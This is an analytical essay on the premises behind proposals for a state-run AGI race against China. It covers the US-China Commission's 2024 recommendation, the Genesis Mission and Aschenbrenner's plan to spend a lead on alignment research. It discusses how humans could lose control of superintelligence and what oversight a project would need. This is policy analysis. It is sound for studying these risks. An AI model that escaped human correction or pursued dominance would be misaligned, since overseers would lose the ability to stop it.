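# The assumptions behind calls for a national AGI project to secure decisive advantage

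## The argument for a national AGI project and the premises it needs

A national AGI project is a programme that a state funds and directs in order to build artificial general intelligence before its rivals do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Proposals usually take the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as their model and China as the rival. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) had already recorded the suggestion that one well-resourced actor could, with a massive engineering effort, reach AGI much sooner than its rivals expected. In 2024, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a recommendation to Congress from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission brought the idea into American politics. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic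 and Google DeepMind currently do the work of developing AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom knew of no public case of a national government running a leading AGI effort.

### The argument in plain steps

The case for a state project starts from what may happen after AGI. Once AI systems can do the research that improves AI, a developer can run them in great numbers as researchers, and each advance makes the next one quicker to find. The name for this very fast progress is an intelligence explosion. Its product would be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (The word has lately acquired a looser use. In September 2026 President Trump relabelled AI in general as "Super Intelligence", a change that Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, explained, and a government website, *America's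 Super Intelligence Initiatives*, now declares that America is in a race for it and intends to win. The argument for a national project turns on the technical sense.)

Supporters expect superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the reasoning, though they reject its conclusion. On this reasoning, AI that can do most labour speeds up growth and invention, and massive economic and technological superiority leads to military superiority. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add two conditions. The leap in military capability must be sudden, because other states could match a gradual gain with projects of their own. Superintelligence must also be able to undo a nuclear power's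 threat to retaliate. They write about superintelligence rather than AGI because a state might profit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if another state built it first.

A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in AI capability. The research group Forethought explains in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a country with a large lead can pause between human-level AI and superintelligence and still finish first. It would use the pause largely for alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment fails, the result may be loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop a powerful system.

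Proponents argue that superintelligence may be only years away and that whoever has it first can dominate everyone else. Since China is trying to get it, they say, the United States must get there first, and a state project has the size and secrecy to do so. They believe the Americans will align the system, keep it under control and use their power well, and they conclude that the risk is better than letting China win.

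### Nine premises

Supporters seldom write out the whole argument. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) identifies one unstated assumption, that a state can control the AGI it develops. A full version of the argument needs nine premises.

| Short name | Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | The first state to reach superintelligence can dominate all others | Forecast |
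| Racing rival | A rival is already racing, or soon will be | Fact about the present, with a forecast attached |
| No interference | A rival would not or could not stop the project | Forecast |
| Pooled effort | One central project is larger or faster than several private ones | Forecast, with past projects as a guide |
| Better secrecy | A central project keeps its secrets better | Fact about security now, with a forecast attached |
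| Alignment in time | Researchers can solve alignment before superintelligence arrives | Forecast |
| State control | Government control keeps the system controllable | Forecast |
| Benevolent hegemon | The winner would treat rivals, allies and its own citizens well | Forecast of conduct, and a value judgement about what "well" means |
| Worse to lose | A rival's victory is worse than the added risk of racing | Value judgement that takes forecasts of risk as inputs |

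The last column matters for settling disagreements. Good intelligence about Chinese laboratories could show whether a rival is racing. Nobody can yet observe whether superintelligence defeats nuclear deterrence, so people debating that premise have to reason from theory and from weaker systems. Two people could also agree on every probability and still disagree about the final premise, because one fears a Chinese-led world more than the other does.

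### What fails without each premise

If AGI would not give a country decisive advantage, no achievement would count as winning the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that nobody speaks of a race for GDP, since no level of GDP counts as having won. Losing would also be much less dangerous, because the leading country could not dominate all the others together, and they might catch up in time. A government could still want better AI than China has, but that is a much more ordinary aim, and Katzke and Futerman point out that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

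The argument's urgency comes from the premise that a rival is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the supporters' view with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. If neither country races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each country does better by racing, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Ranking racing alone above mutual restraint assumes that a country prefers dominance to shared restraint. A state that wants only its own safety, which is how Katzke and Futerman model states, has little reason to prefer dominance, so its case for racing rests almost entirely on the belief that the other side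 is racing or will.

The no-interference premise is easy to overlook because it concerns the period before anyone has superintelligence. Even if the decisive advantage premise is true, the project could fail if a rival sabotaged the data centres or went to war first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives as one example a Russian threat of nuclear war if the United States attempts an intelligence explosion.

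Two premises explain why the state should centralize work that private companies are already doing. If the premise about pooled effort is false, the government could want to win and still leave the companies alone. That premise is technical as well as organizational. Pooling gives one team all the computing power, but money and chips help most once the remaining problems are clear enough for engineers to work on. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* calls this stage a "runway", when the main theoretical breakthroughs have been made and a massively funded project could do the rest. Physicists had reached that stage with the atomic bomb by 1942.

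If the premise of better secrecy is false, a rival can get the model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Forethought gives a lead less value when theft is more likely. A year's advantage is worth much less if the other side may be able to steal the result next month. Terrorists could also benefit from a leak, and Barnett and Scher count the spread of dangerous capabilities as a separate way for a national project to fail.

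The argument needs the premise that alignment will be solved in time, because otherwise it matters much less who wins. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) makes this point in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, where she advises a future American project that powerful AI nobody controls would endanger humanity wherever it was built. To the worry that haste leaves too little time for alignment, supporters reply that the research may depend on having advanced systems, both to study and to use as researchers, in which case slower development would also slow the safety work.

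The premise about state control concerns institutions and is separate from alignment. Even if a method for aligning superintelligence existed, a government in a hurry could fail to use it or ignore engineers who warned that it was not working. Without this premise, safety is no longer a reason to prefer a government project to a company. Hastings-Woodhouse gives an idea of what safe state control would require in practice: a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse a new training run, risk thresholds that halt development, a protected channel for dissent, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks.

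How much the argument relies on the benevolent hegemon premise depends on whom it is meant to persuade. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate an argument from national self-interest, which only has to show that winning is good for the country that wins, from a moral argument, which has to show that its victory is much better for the world. The moral argument fails if the winner would abuse its power abroad. The self-interest argument can still hold in that case, but it needs the winner to treat its own citizens well, since they would gain nothing if their government used superintelligence against them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to plan in detail how to use a decisive advantage without violence, without taking away adversaries' sovereignty and without provoking retaliation, though she allows that this may be impossible.

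The worse-to-lose premise requires weighing the danger of a rival's victory against the danger of catastrophe. Racing is worth it only if the fall in the chance of a rival's victory, times how bad that victory would be, exceeds the rise in the chance of catastrophe, times how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose, for illustration, that racing made a rival's victory 20 percentage points less likely and loss of control 5 points more likely. Racing would then be worth it if the rival's victory were more than a quarter as bad as loss of control. People who expect loss of control to end in human extinction will rarely accept that trade, though those who regard permanent totalitarian rule as nearly as bad as extinction may accept it readily. The argument fails without this premise, even if the other eight hold.

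### The shorter list of four

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind racing: that AGI is technically feasible soon; that controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage; that a nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage; and that some other actor is racing or is likely to. Decisive advantage and the racing rival are also among the nine premises listed here. The assumption about security matches half of the premise "worse to lose", the half about how bad defeat would be. Early feasibility has no row of its own because all nine premises assume it.

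The lists differ in length because they address different questions. *Against racing to AGI* considers whether any actor, including a company, should hurry, so it doesn't need premises about central projects and government custody, and it discusses misalignment and misuse as costs of racing. Barnett and Scher do examine a US national project, and the seven ways they list for it to fail are closer to the nine premises. These are too small a lead, the spread of dangerous capabilities, war, hardware or software limits, misalignment, no decisive advantage in the end, and a failure of governance such as an authoritarian seizure of power.

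### Forms a project could take

"Manhattan Project" suggests government laboratories, but there are several ways to organize a national effort, and they lean on different premises.

The case for outright ownership needs all nine premises. The state takes over the companies or builds a laboratory itself, so this option depends the most on pooled effort, better secrecy and state control. But public ownership is not in itself a national AGI project. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into government agencies that produce AI as a public good, and its case does not require decisive advantage. Partial ownership can have similar motives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that in June 2026 Trump raised the possibility of government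 stakes in the leading AI companies, days after Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take half of their stock for a public fund. Sanders said his purpose was to share the wealth.

Under contracts, the laboratories stay private and the government directs them as a customer. Bostrom compares this with the American defence industry, where the state usually owns no shares in Lockheed Martin or Boeing but has great power over them because it is their main buyer, grants the security clearances and places its own staff in their plants. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the president might go further and use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies accept government contracts and to direct the supply of computing resources, until nobody outside the project could train a leading model. Lawyers dispute whether the president could do this without Congress or the courts. A contract project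 needs the same premises about rivals, alignment and the use of victory as outright ownership does. It needs the premise about pooled effort only if the government gathers the work in one place, and its secrecy depends on the security at the companies' own sites.

Soft nationalization means growing state authority over private AI companies without a change of ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sets out a likely American sequence. The state first monitors the laboratories through reports and model tests. It then requires its permission for some training runs and releases, and later draws the laboratories into classified work with priority access to chips and power. Formal takeover remains a last resort. A government might take many of these steps just to keep hacking tools or biological weapons out of the wrong hands, and the argument for doing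 so would need none of the premises about winning. If the aim is decisive advantage, the argument does need those premises, except the one about pooled effort, since the companies stay separate. It also relies more on the premise about state control, because officials have authority over systems that other people build and run.

An allied project, in which several democracies build AGI together against China, rests on the same nine premises, except that the winner and benevolent hegemon is a coalition instead of one country. The claim that the project would improve secrecy becomes harder to defend. Bostrom raises this objection to an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, because its staff would come from many countries and might have diplomatic protection.

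A fully international project that includes China departs furthest from the original argument. If every capable state joined and gave up its own effort, there would be no racing rival, nobody outside with the means to interfere, and no enemy victory to weigh against the risks. Getting them all to join would be difficult. Bostrom recalls that Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite consortium, did not prevent the Soviet Union from building a competing system, Intersputnik. It would still be uncertain whether the members would jointly act benevolently, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. Alignment would still have to be solvable, but with no competitor the project could take as long as the work required.

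## The US-China Commission's 2024 recommendation and what followed

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the Commission, an advisory body, in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to report each year on how trade with China affects American security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members, who cannot spend money or make rules, but Congress sometimes acts on their ideas. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, the commissioner Michael Kuiken, a former adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, cited the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies, as an example.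 He said members of Congress have to deal with "the alligators closest to the boat", while the commissioners look for more distant problems.

### The recommendation and the evidence behind it

The Commission asked Congress for two measures. One would give the executive branch funding and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, and a supplier has little reason to build a data centre or a power plant for the government unless its contract runs for several years.

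The other measure is a "DX rating" for the goods that AI development needs. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act, companies generally have to fill the government's rated orders before their other orders. Rated orders are either DO or DX, and DX orders take priority over DO orders. If a chipmaker could not supply everyone, the AGI project would get its chips before private customers did. The Commission did not name an agency to run the project, and it gave no specific funding plan, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*.

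The project's goal is ambiguous. The Commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, but adds in the same sentence that they would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard comes close to superintelligence, and a system could meet the first without meeting it. Congress could not tell from this definition which kind of system it was funding or when the project had succeeded.

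All 12 members voted for the report, but they voted on its 32 recommendations as a whole, so a member could have voted for it despite objecting to the AGI proposal. The Commission had held six hearings that year and heard 59 witnesses. Commissioners Michael Wessel and Jacob Helberg chaired the hearing most relevant to AGI, which took place on 1 February 2024 and dealt with emerging technologies in general. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, provided testimony for that hearing titled *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, which covers investment in Chinese AI, the institutions behind its commercial development, and how China regulates it.

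The hearing fed into the technology chapter of the Commission's full report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The chapter surveys chips, cloud computing, models, data and military uses, and finds the United States ahead in most of what AI requires. Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and Alibaba's chairman put Chinese AI firms at least two years behind American ones. The Commission called the two countries "neck-and-neck" in emerging technologies as a whole, which include batteries, where China leads. It therefore recommended a crash programme in a field where its own evidence showed American companies already ahead without one. Supporters can answer that a lead can shrink, and that China's DeepSeek released a model that surprised Washington two months after the report came out.

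### Which premises the Commission relied on

The Commission did not explicitly argue for any of the nine premises that a full case for a national project needs. Its wording implies several of them, and commissioners supplied others in response to journalists' questions.

| Premise | Recommendation and technology chapter | Commissioners to the press |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | Implicit, in a weaker form | Kuiken thinks it critical to be the "first mover" |
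| Racing rival | Implicit | Explicit (Helberg) |
| No interference | Absent | Absent |
| Pooled effort | Implicit | Kuiken expects contracts with companies |
| Better secrecy | Absent, though the chapter covers other leaks to China | Absent |
| Alignment in time | Absent | Kuiken acknowledges risks "along the way" |
| State control | Absent | Kuiken leaves the design to the executive branch |
| Benevolent hegemon | Implicit | Explicit (Kuiken) |
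| Worse to lose | Implicit | Kuiken prefers American possession, but does not weigh the added risk |

On the first premise, the Commission claims that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power its way and profit from it for decades. This is much weaker than claiming that the leader will dominate all rivals, and it hardly justifies a wartime programme. It also applies as much to batteries as to AGI, and nothing in the chapter's discussion of AI suggests that an AGI could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

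A more serious omission is alignment: the chapter does not discuss how engineers would keep an AGI under control. Its passage on AI safety concerns diplomacy, namely China's attendance at the British AI Safety Summit in 2023, the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to hold talks, and a meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024. The Commission pays more attention to security. It worries about Chinese companies renting American chips through the cloud, building on open American models and sitting on the boards of American start-ups, but it does not explain how the AGI project would protect its own model weights. It also does not settle who would command the system. The executive branch would sign the contracts and the defence secretary would rate the orders, but no office has the job of approving or stopping a training run.

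One defense of the Commission is that a recommendation to Congress is short and legislation would fill in the details. Kuiken made a similar point to Axios in early 2025, saying the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch". When the interviewer then asked how they had accounted for the danger that humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken answered, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He acknowledged that there were risks to confront and conversations to have. But he addressed who should own AGI rather than whether anyone would control it, and so took for granted the alignment premise that the Commission left out.

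Asked about regulation in the same interview, the Commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, said that the Trump administration was not completely opposed to rules and that he would worry more if Americans were "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

### Whether China is racing

When the report appeared, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist writing a book on the race to superintelligence, searched the report for evidence of this and found very little. In its 793 pages he counted a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. The Commission does document China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, set out in a 2017 State Council plan. But Lovely pointed out that the plan's target was an AI industry worth one trillion renminbi, which is in line with ordinary market forecasts.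 A government that expected AGI to transform its economy would presumably have aimed higher. He compared the Commission's warning to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

Lovely also listed technical mistakes, which do appear in the chapter. The Commission refers to a product named "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". The Commission cites hardly any evidence on AGI, and these mistakes reduce the weight a reader should give to its judgement where it cites none, though they have no bearing on what China intends.

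Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment, but the commissioners may have had evidence that the public report leaves out, since they received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex. However, the briefing topics they listed publicly include Taiwan, Hong Kong and European views of China, but not AI. Kuiken offered a better defense of the recommendation. He told Axios that when he proposed the idea to his colleagues, he urged them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. On this view, the US should race as a precaution, even without proof that China is racing. But the same reasoning would justify racing any capable rival at any time, and it would also justify China racing the US. Lovely did not claim to know that China wasn't racing, and a plan from 2017 is a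 poor guide to what its leaders thought in 2024.

Sources from 2025 and 2026 describe a China that competes hard in AI without clearly trying to reach AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Chinese leaders do not talk publicly as if they were racing, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that went with the nuclear arms race. However, all three authors oppose racing, and a lack of public signs is weak evidence about a programme that a government would want to hide. The paper also cites an October 2025 NBC News report that talk of superintelligence had begun in China. China's public actions look like a campaign for market share. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that Beijing uses state policy and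 capital to spread open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that other countries will depend on them. It also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A government that expected its best model to bring dominance would be unlikely to give the weights away. In November 2026, however, a bulletin in the Commission's *All Announcements* reported that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models, which suggests that Beijing may be starting to treat the best ones as strategic assets.

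### Whether a central project would be larger or faster

Kuiken had in mind something looser than the single combined effort that the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. He told Axios that the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", and he described the wartime bomb project and the Apollo moon programme as contracts with industry too. Such contracts give the companies money and priority but leave them separate. In the short run, a DX rating only changes who gets the existing chips, so companies outside the project would slow down while those inside sped up. Long contracts can raise the total supply, but only once the new factories, power plants and data centres are running.

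A merger would pool much more. Suppose four companies have equal computing power and each doubles it every year. A project that took over all four would immediately have four times as much as any one of them, which would take a single company two years to reach. That is a large gain if computing power is what limits progress, but it comes only once, and it is smaller if the companies have to keep serving the customers whose payments finance the next data centre. A project that turned those customers away would have to replace their money with taxes.

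A merger also leaves fewer independent attempts at a hard problem. If four teams each had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a necessary method within a year, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. The merged team might exceed that figure, because its researchers could share results that competitors keep from one another and avoid repeating failed experiments. But its management could also commit everyone to the wrong approach, and there would be no American rival left to show that another approach works.

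A government would find it hard to outspend the companies. According to the Commission's technology chapter, American spending on research and development was $806 billion in 2021, or 3.46 per cent of GDP, so one per cent of GDP was about $233 billion. A programme of that size would have been enormous for public research, but it would still have spent less than half of the $529 billion that American high-tech multinationals put into research and development that year. Only part of the private money went to AI, so the comparison overstates the companies' advantage. Even so, a government would get more from steering the companies' spending than from trying to replace it, and it would not need a central laboratory to do so.

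The same chapter presents evidence on central direction in China, but the Commission did not apply it to its own proposal. China's state-run Project 596 produced an atomic bomb in 1964, and later state programmes funded work that led to the Tianhe-1A, for a time the world's fastest computer. The record is worse for the government's "guidance funds", which mix public and private capital to steer money into industries such as AI. Researchers at CSET found that most of these funds fall short, and blamed unrealistic goals, bureaucracy, bad management, fear of risk and a lack of market discipline. But Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, complained in 2024 that China had too many large language models and was wasting computing power on them, a problem with competition that pooling would address.

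These examples fit the "runway" idea from *Roadmap to a Roadmap*. The bomb and the supercomputer had clear specifications, but nobody has written one for AGI, and the Commission's two-part definition does not supply it. If more computing power and known methods are enough, a central project could well be faster. If AGI still needs new ideas, the better evidence supports competition, since American companies were competing with one another when they built the lead that the Commission described.

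### The Genesis Mission

President Trump's administration chose a different kind of programme, the Genesis Mission, which it launched on 24 November 2025. According to *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the mission brings 15 federal agencies together with companies, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories to work on scientific problems with AI. The agencies include NASA and the Departments of Energy, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services. In July 2026 officials chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. That month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion, according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. He called the mission "the crown jewel of American AI for science".

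| | Commission's recommendation | Administration's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Acquire AGI before China | Speed up scientific research with AI |
| Money | Multiyear funding, no sum | More than $5 billion |
| Who does the work | AI, cloud and data centre companies under contract | Agencies, national laboratories, universities and companies |
| Help with supply | DX rating for AI goods | Faster federal permits for data centres |
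| Winning means | Having AGI first | Having the largest AI "ecosystem" |

Both programmes treat China as the rival, and Republican members of the committee defended the Genesis Mission as a way to stay ahead of it. The main difference is that the Commission wanted the government to obtain a particular kind of system, whereas the Genesis Mission applies AI to other problems. It can succeed without AGI, and it would be worth having even if no country ever gained a decisive advantage. It also consists of many separate projects rather than one pooled effort. Kratsios told the committee that American leadership depended on having a "vibrant" range of both open and closed models, which is an argument for keeping several developers. The faster permits come from a separate order of July 2025, which removes delays in construction but does not give anyone's chip orders priority.

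Five billion dollars is also a modest sum, about one per cent of what high-tech multinationals spent on research and development in 2021. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, argued that the administration was at the same time weakening American science through uncertain research funding and fewer places for graduate students, while China recruited researchers from the United States.

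The administration's new "Super Intelligence" label makes the Genesis Mission sound closer to the Commission's proposal than it is. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists it as an "SI-for-Science" programme, alongside a technology competition for schoolchildren. The website describes a race to build the largest AI ecosystem and says the winner will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. A country that came second in that race would still gain something. Another of the administration's orders promotes the export of American chips, models and standards to allies, which makes more sense if the country wants foreigners to build on its technology than if it hopes to surprise the world with a secret superintelligence.

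### What became of the idea at the Commission

The commissioners did not press the proposal for long. None of the six hearings behind the Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) had AI as its main subject. The first of that year's ten priority recommendations was a single federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* (2025). Kuiken and fellow commissioner Leland Miller told ChinaTalk that this body would bring together the offices that handle export controls and sanctions, where decisions tend to stall among mid-level officials.

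The argument that the first country to succeed gains the advantage survived, but it was now mainly about quantum computing. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the Commission's prediction that whoever leads in quantum technology "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy.

Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI project to Axios, were chair and vice chair of the Commission when its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) appeared on 18 November 2026. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes several of the report's AI proposals. Chinese open-weight models would need independent security reviews before use in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to show that their sales did not use up manufacturing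 capacity that Americans need. A "US Data Initiative" would coordinate federal data management. The summary does not include an AGI project, but it covers only some of the 30 recommendations. Kuiken's priorities had changed by August 2026, when he told Reuters that a national data strategy was the Commission's most important recommendation. The Chinese news site 观察者网 relayed his remarks in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026).

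The Commission has not publicly withdrawn the 2024 proposal, and its staff still use the definition of AGI that came with it, which appears among the key concepts in a 2026 Commission working paper on China's open models, *Two Loops*. But the paper is concerned with a different source of advantage. *Two Loops* argues that open models reduce the computing power a factory needs to use AI, and that factories using AI produce data that improves it. China has more manufacturing to learn from, so it could gain an advantage even if American controls kept it short of chips for training. If that is right, the United States could build the most capable model first and still fall behind in the industries that use AI, which the 2024 recommendation did not provide for.

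## Aschenbrenner's plan to spend a lead over China on safety

The Commission did not explain how a country could race towards AGI and still be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner had offered an explanation five months earlier in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published online in June 2024. He argues that a country has room to slow down when the work becomes dangerous only if it is far enough ahead of its rivals. Aschenbrenner had spent a year at OpenAI researching how to align future systems. He has since turned the series into an investment thesis for a $1.5 billion hedge fund, according to Goldman (2025) in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, so he now has a financial stake in some of his forecasts.

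### From automated research to an American settlement

In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that an AI system could do an AI researcher's job without a body or a physical laboratory, because the job consists of reading papers, thinking of experiments, running them on a computer and interpreting the results. He thinks AI systems could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027, when there would be enough chips to run perhaps 100 million such systems.

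Better algorithms already reduce the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year. Ten years at that rate would give a 100,000-fold improvement, and Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers could achieve it in one year. He estimates that a million times more researchers would speed up progress tenfold rather than a millionfold, because they would have no more computing power for experiments than human researchers would.

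Aschenbrenner takes several objections seriously, including that AI might automate only part of AI research. If AI did 70 per cent of the work instantly, people would still need 30 per cent of the original time for the rest, so research could go at most 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold gain requires AI to take over at least 90 per cent. He accepts that the last tasks may be hard to automate and allows a year or two for them, which brings his estimate to 2028. He credits a friend, James Bradbury, with perhaps the most compelling counterargument, which is that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, and if extra research effort mattered so much, they should be contributing more to progress at the leading laboratories than they do.

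The government gets involved at about the same time. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that officials will become alarmed as AI improves, that the leading laboratories will "voluntarily" merge, and that Congress will provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. By 2028 at the latest, he expects a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He expects the intelligence explosion to follow in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later assessment, calls the project "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history". Aschenbrenner expects a looser arrangement, perhaps a joint venture or defence contracts. He presents the project mainly as a prediction, though he also calls it the only sane option.

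The project would need much better security than the companies have. *Lock Down the Labs* recommends data centres with no connection to outside networks, strict vetting, and secure rooms for all research staff.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner proposes that the last stage be a settlement on American terms, offered to China once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading dangerous systems. Close allies would have a fuller partnership, which he compares to the secret wartime agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt to pool their work on the atomic bomb.

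### How the forecasts look in December 2026

Most of Aschenbrenner's main forecasts are for 2027 or later, including the one that matters most to the safety plan, that research will be ten times faster by 2028. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible, because AI coding agents now do a crucial part of the engineering behind new AI systems. The use of these agents does not show how much faster research has become.

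One of Aschenbrenner's forecasts with an earlier date was that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* (2026), an assessment that Anthropic's model Claude largely carried out in March, called this his clearest miss. The best figure at the time was $60 billion, so he was off by less than a factor of two with about three months left.

The US government has not yet acted as Aschenbrenner predicted, though his deadline of 2028 has not passed. The laboratories remain separate, and the Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in science. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

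Aschenbrenner also expected the leading companies' secrecy to eventually leave open models a couple of years behind theirs, but the best open models are only months behind.

### How a lead becomes time for research

Aschenbrenner's safety plan depends on the lead. If evidence of danger appeared during the intelligence explosion, the project could "cash in" part of its lead, for instance by delaying six months or moving much of its computing power from capability to alignment. He explains in *Superalignment* why the time would be valuable. Developers now align models largely by having people rate their answers and training the models on the ratings. This will fail when people can no longer judge the answers, such as a million lines of code in a language the system invented. He hopes researchers can align systems somewhat smarter than people and then use them to work out how to align stronger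 ones. That depends on whether AI can do alignment research reliably. An intelligence explosion could take less than a year, which leaves little time to notice and fix a failing method.

If the United States has a three-month lead and research is running ten times faster than normal, the project can fit 30 months of ordinary research into that lead. But capability also advances by 30 months' worth in that time unless the project holds it back, so a system may be obsolete by the time alignment researchers finish studying it. If the project does hold capability back, China keeps advancing, and each month of holding back uses up a month of the lead.

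The project could also slow down without stopping. Assume that the rival follows the same path three months behind, at full speed, and that the project can divide its research freely between capability and alignment. If a share *f* goes to capability, the rival draws level after 3 ÷ (1 − *f*) months. The project does 10 × (1 − *f*) months' worth of alignment research in each of those months, so it completes 30 months' worth in total, whatever the value of *f*.

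| Share of research spent on capability | Months until the rival draws level | Alignment research done (ordinary months) | Capability progress made (ordinary months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| Half | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| Three quarters | 12 | 30 | 90 |
| All | Never | 0 | 10 every month |

A gentle slowdown lasts longer than a full stop, but it yields no more alignment research and leaves researchers with a more powerful system at the end. The project gets the most safety from its lead by stopping completely at the right moment, but that is also the hardest decision to defend to a government that wants to win.

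The example assumes that alignment research speeds up as much as capability research. Aschenbrenner worries that it might not, because researchers have clearer ways to measure capability than alignment. If alignment research only doubled in speed, the three months would allow six months' worth of alignment work.

The size of the lead matters even more. The six-month delay Aschenbrenner has in mind would leave the project 18 months ahead if it started with a two-year lead, but three months behind if it started with a three-month lead. Similarly, he writes in *Lock Down the Labs* that a lead of one to two years gives a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one to two months gives none.

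Theft of the model's weights would destroy the lead at once. Suppose the project stops all capability work, and a month later the rival copies the weights of its automated researcher. The project has done 10 months' worth of alignment research and was counting on another 20. But the rival now has the same system, and any further delay would put the project behind. Aschenbrenner says this is perhaps the scenario that most keeps him up at night. The rival would still need chips to run the system. With a tenth of the project's computing power, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. But he thinks China could build data centres and power plants faster than the United States, and might take less care.

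Security also takes time. A project that reached the brink of superintelligence without good security would have to stop and build it, using up lead meant for alignment. Even routine precautions that slowed research by 10 per cent would shorten the lead by about a month every ten months. Aschenbrenner accepts the delay because a faster project would lose its whole lead if its results leaked to China.

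### How large the lead is

The lead in the example is close to the gap researchers have measured between the best closed models, which are mostly American, and the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese.

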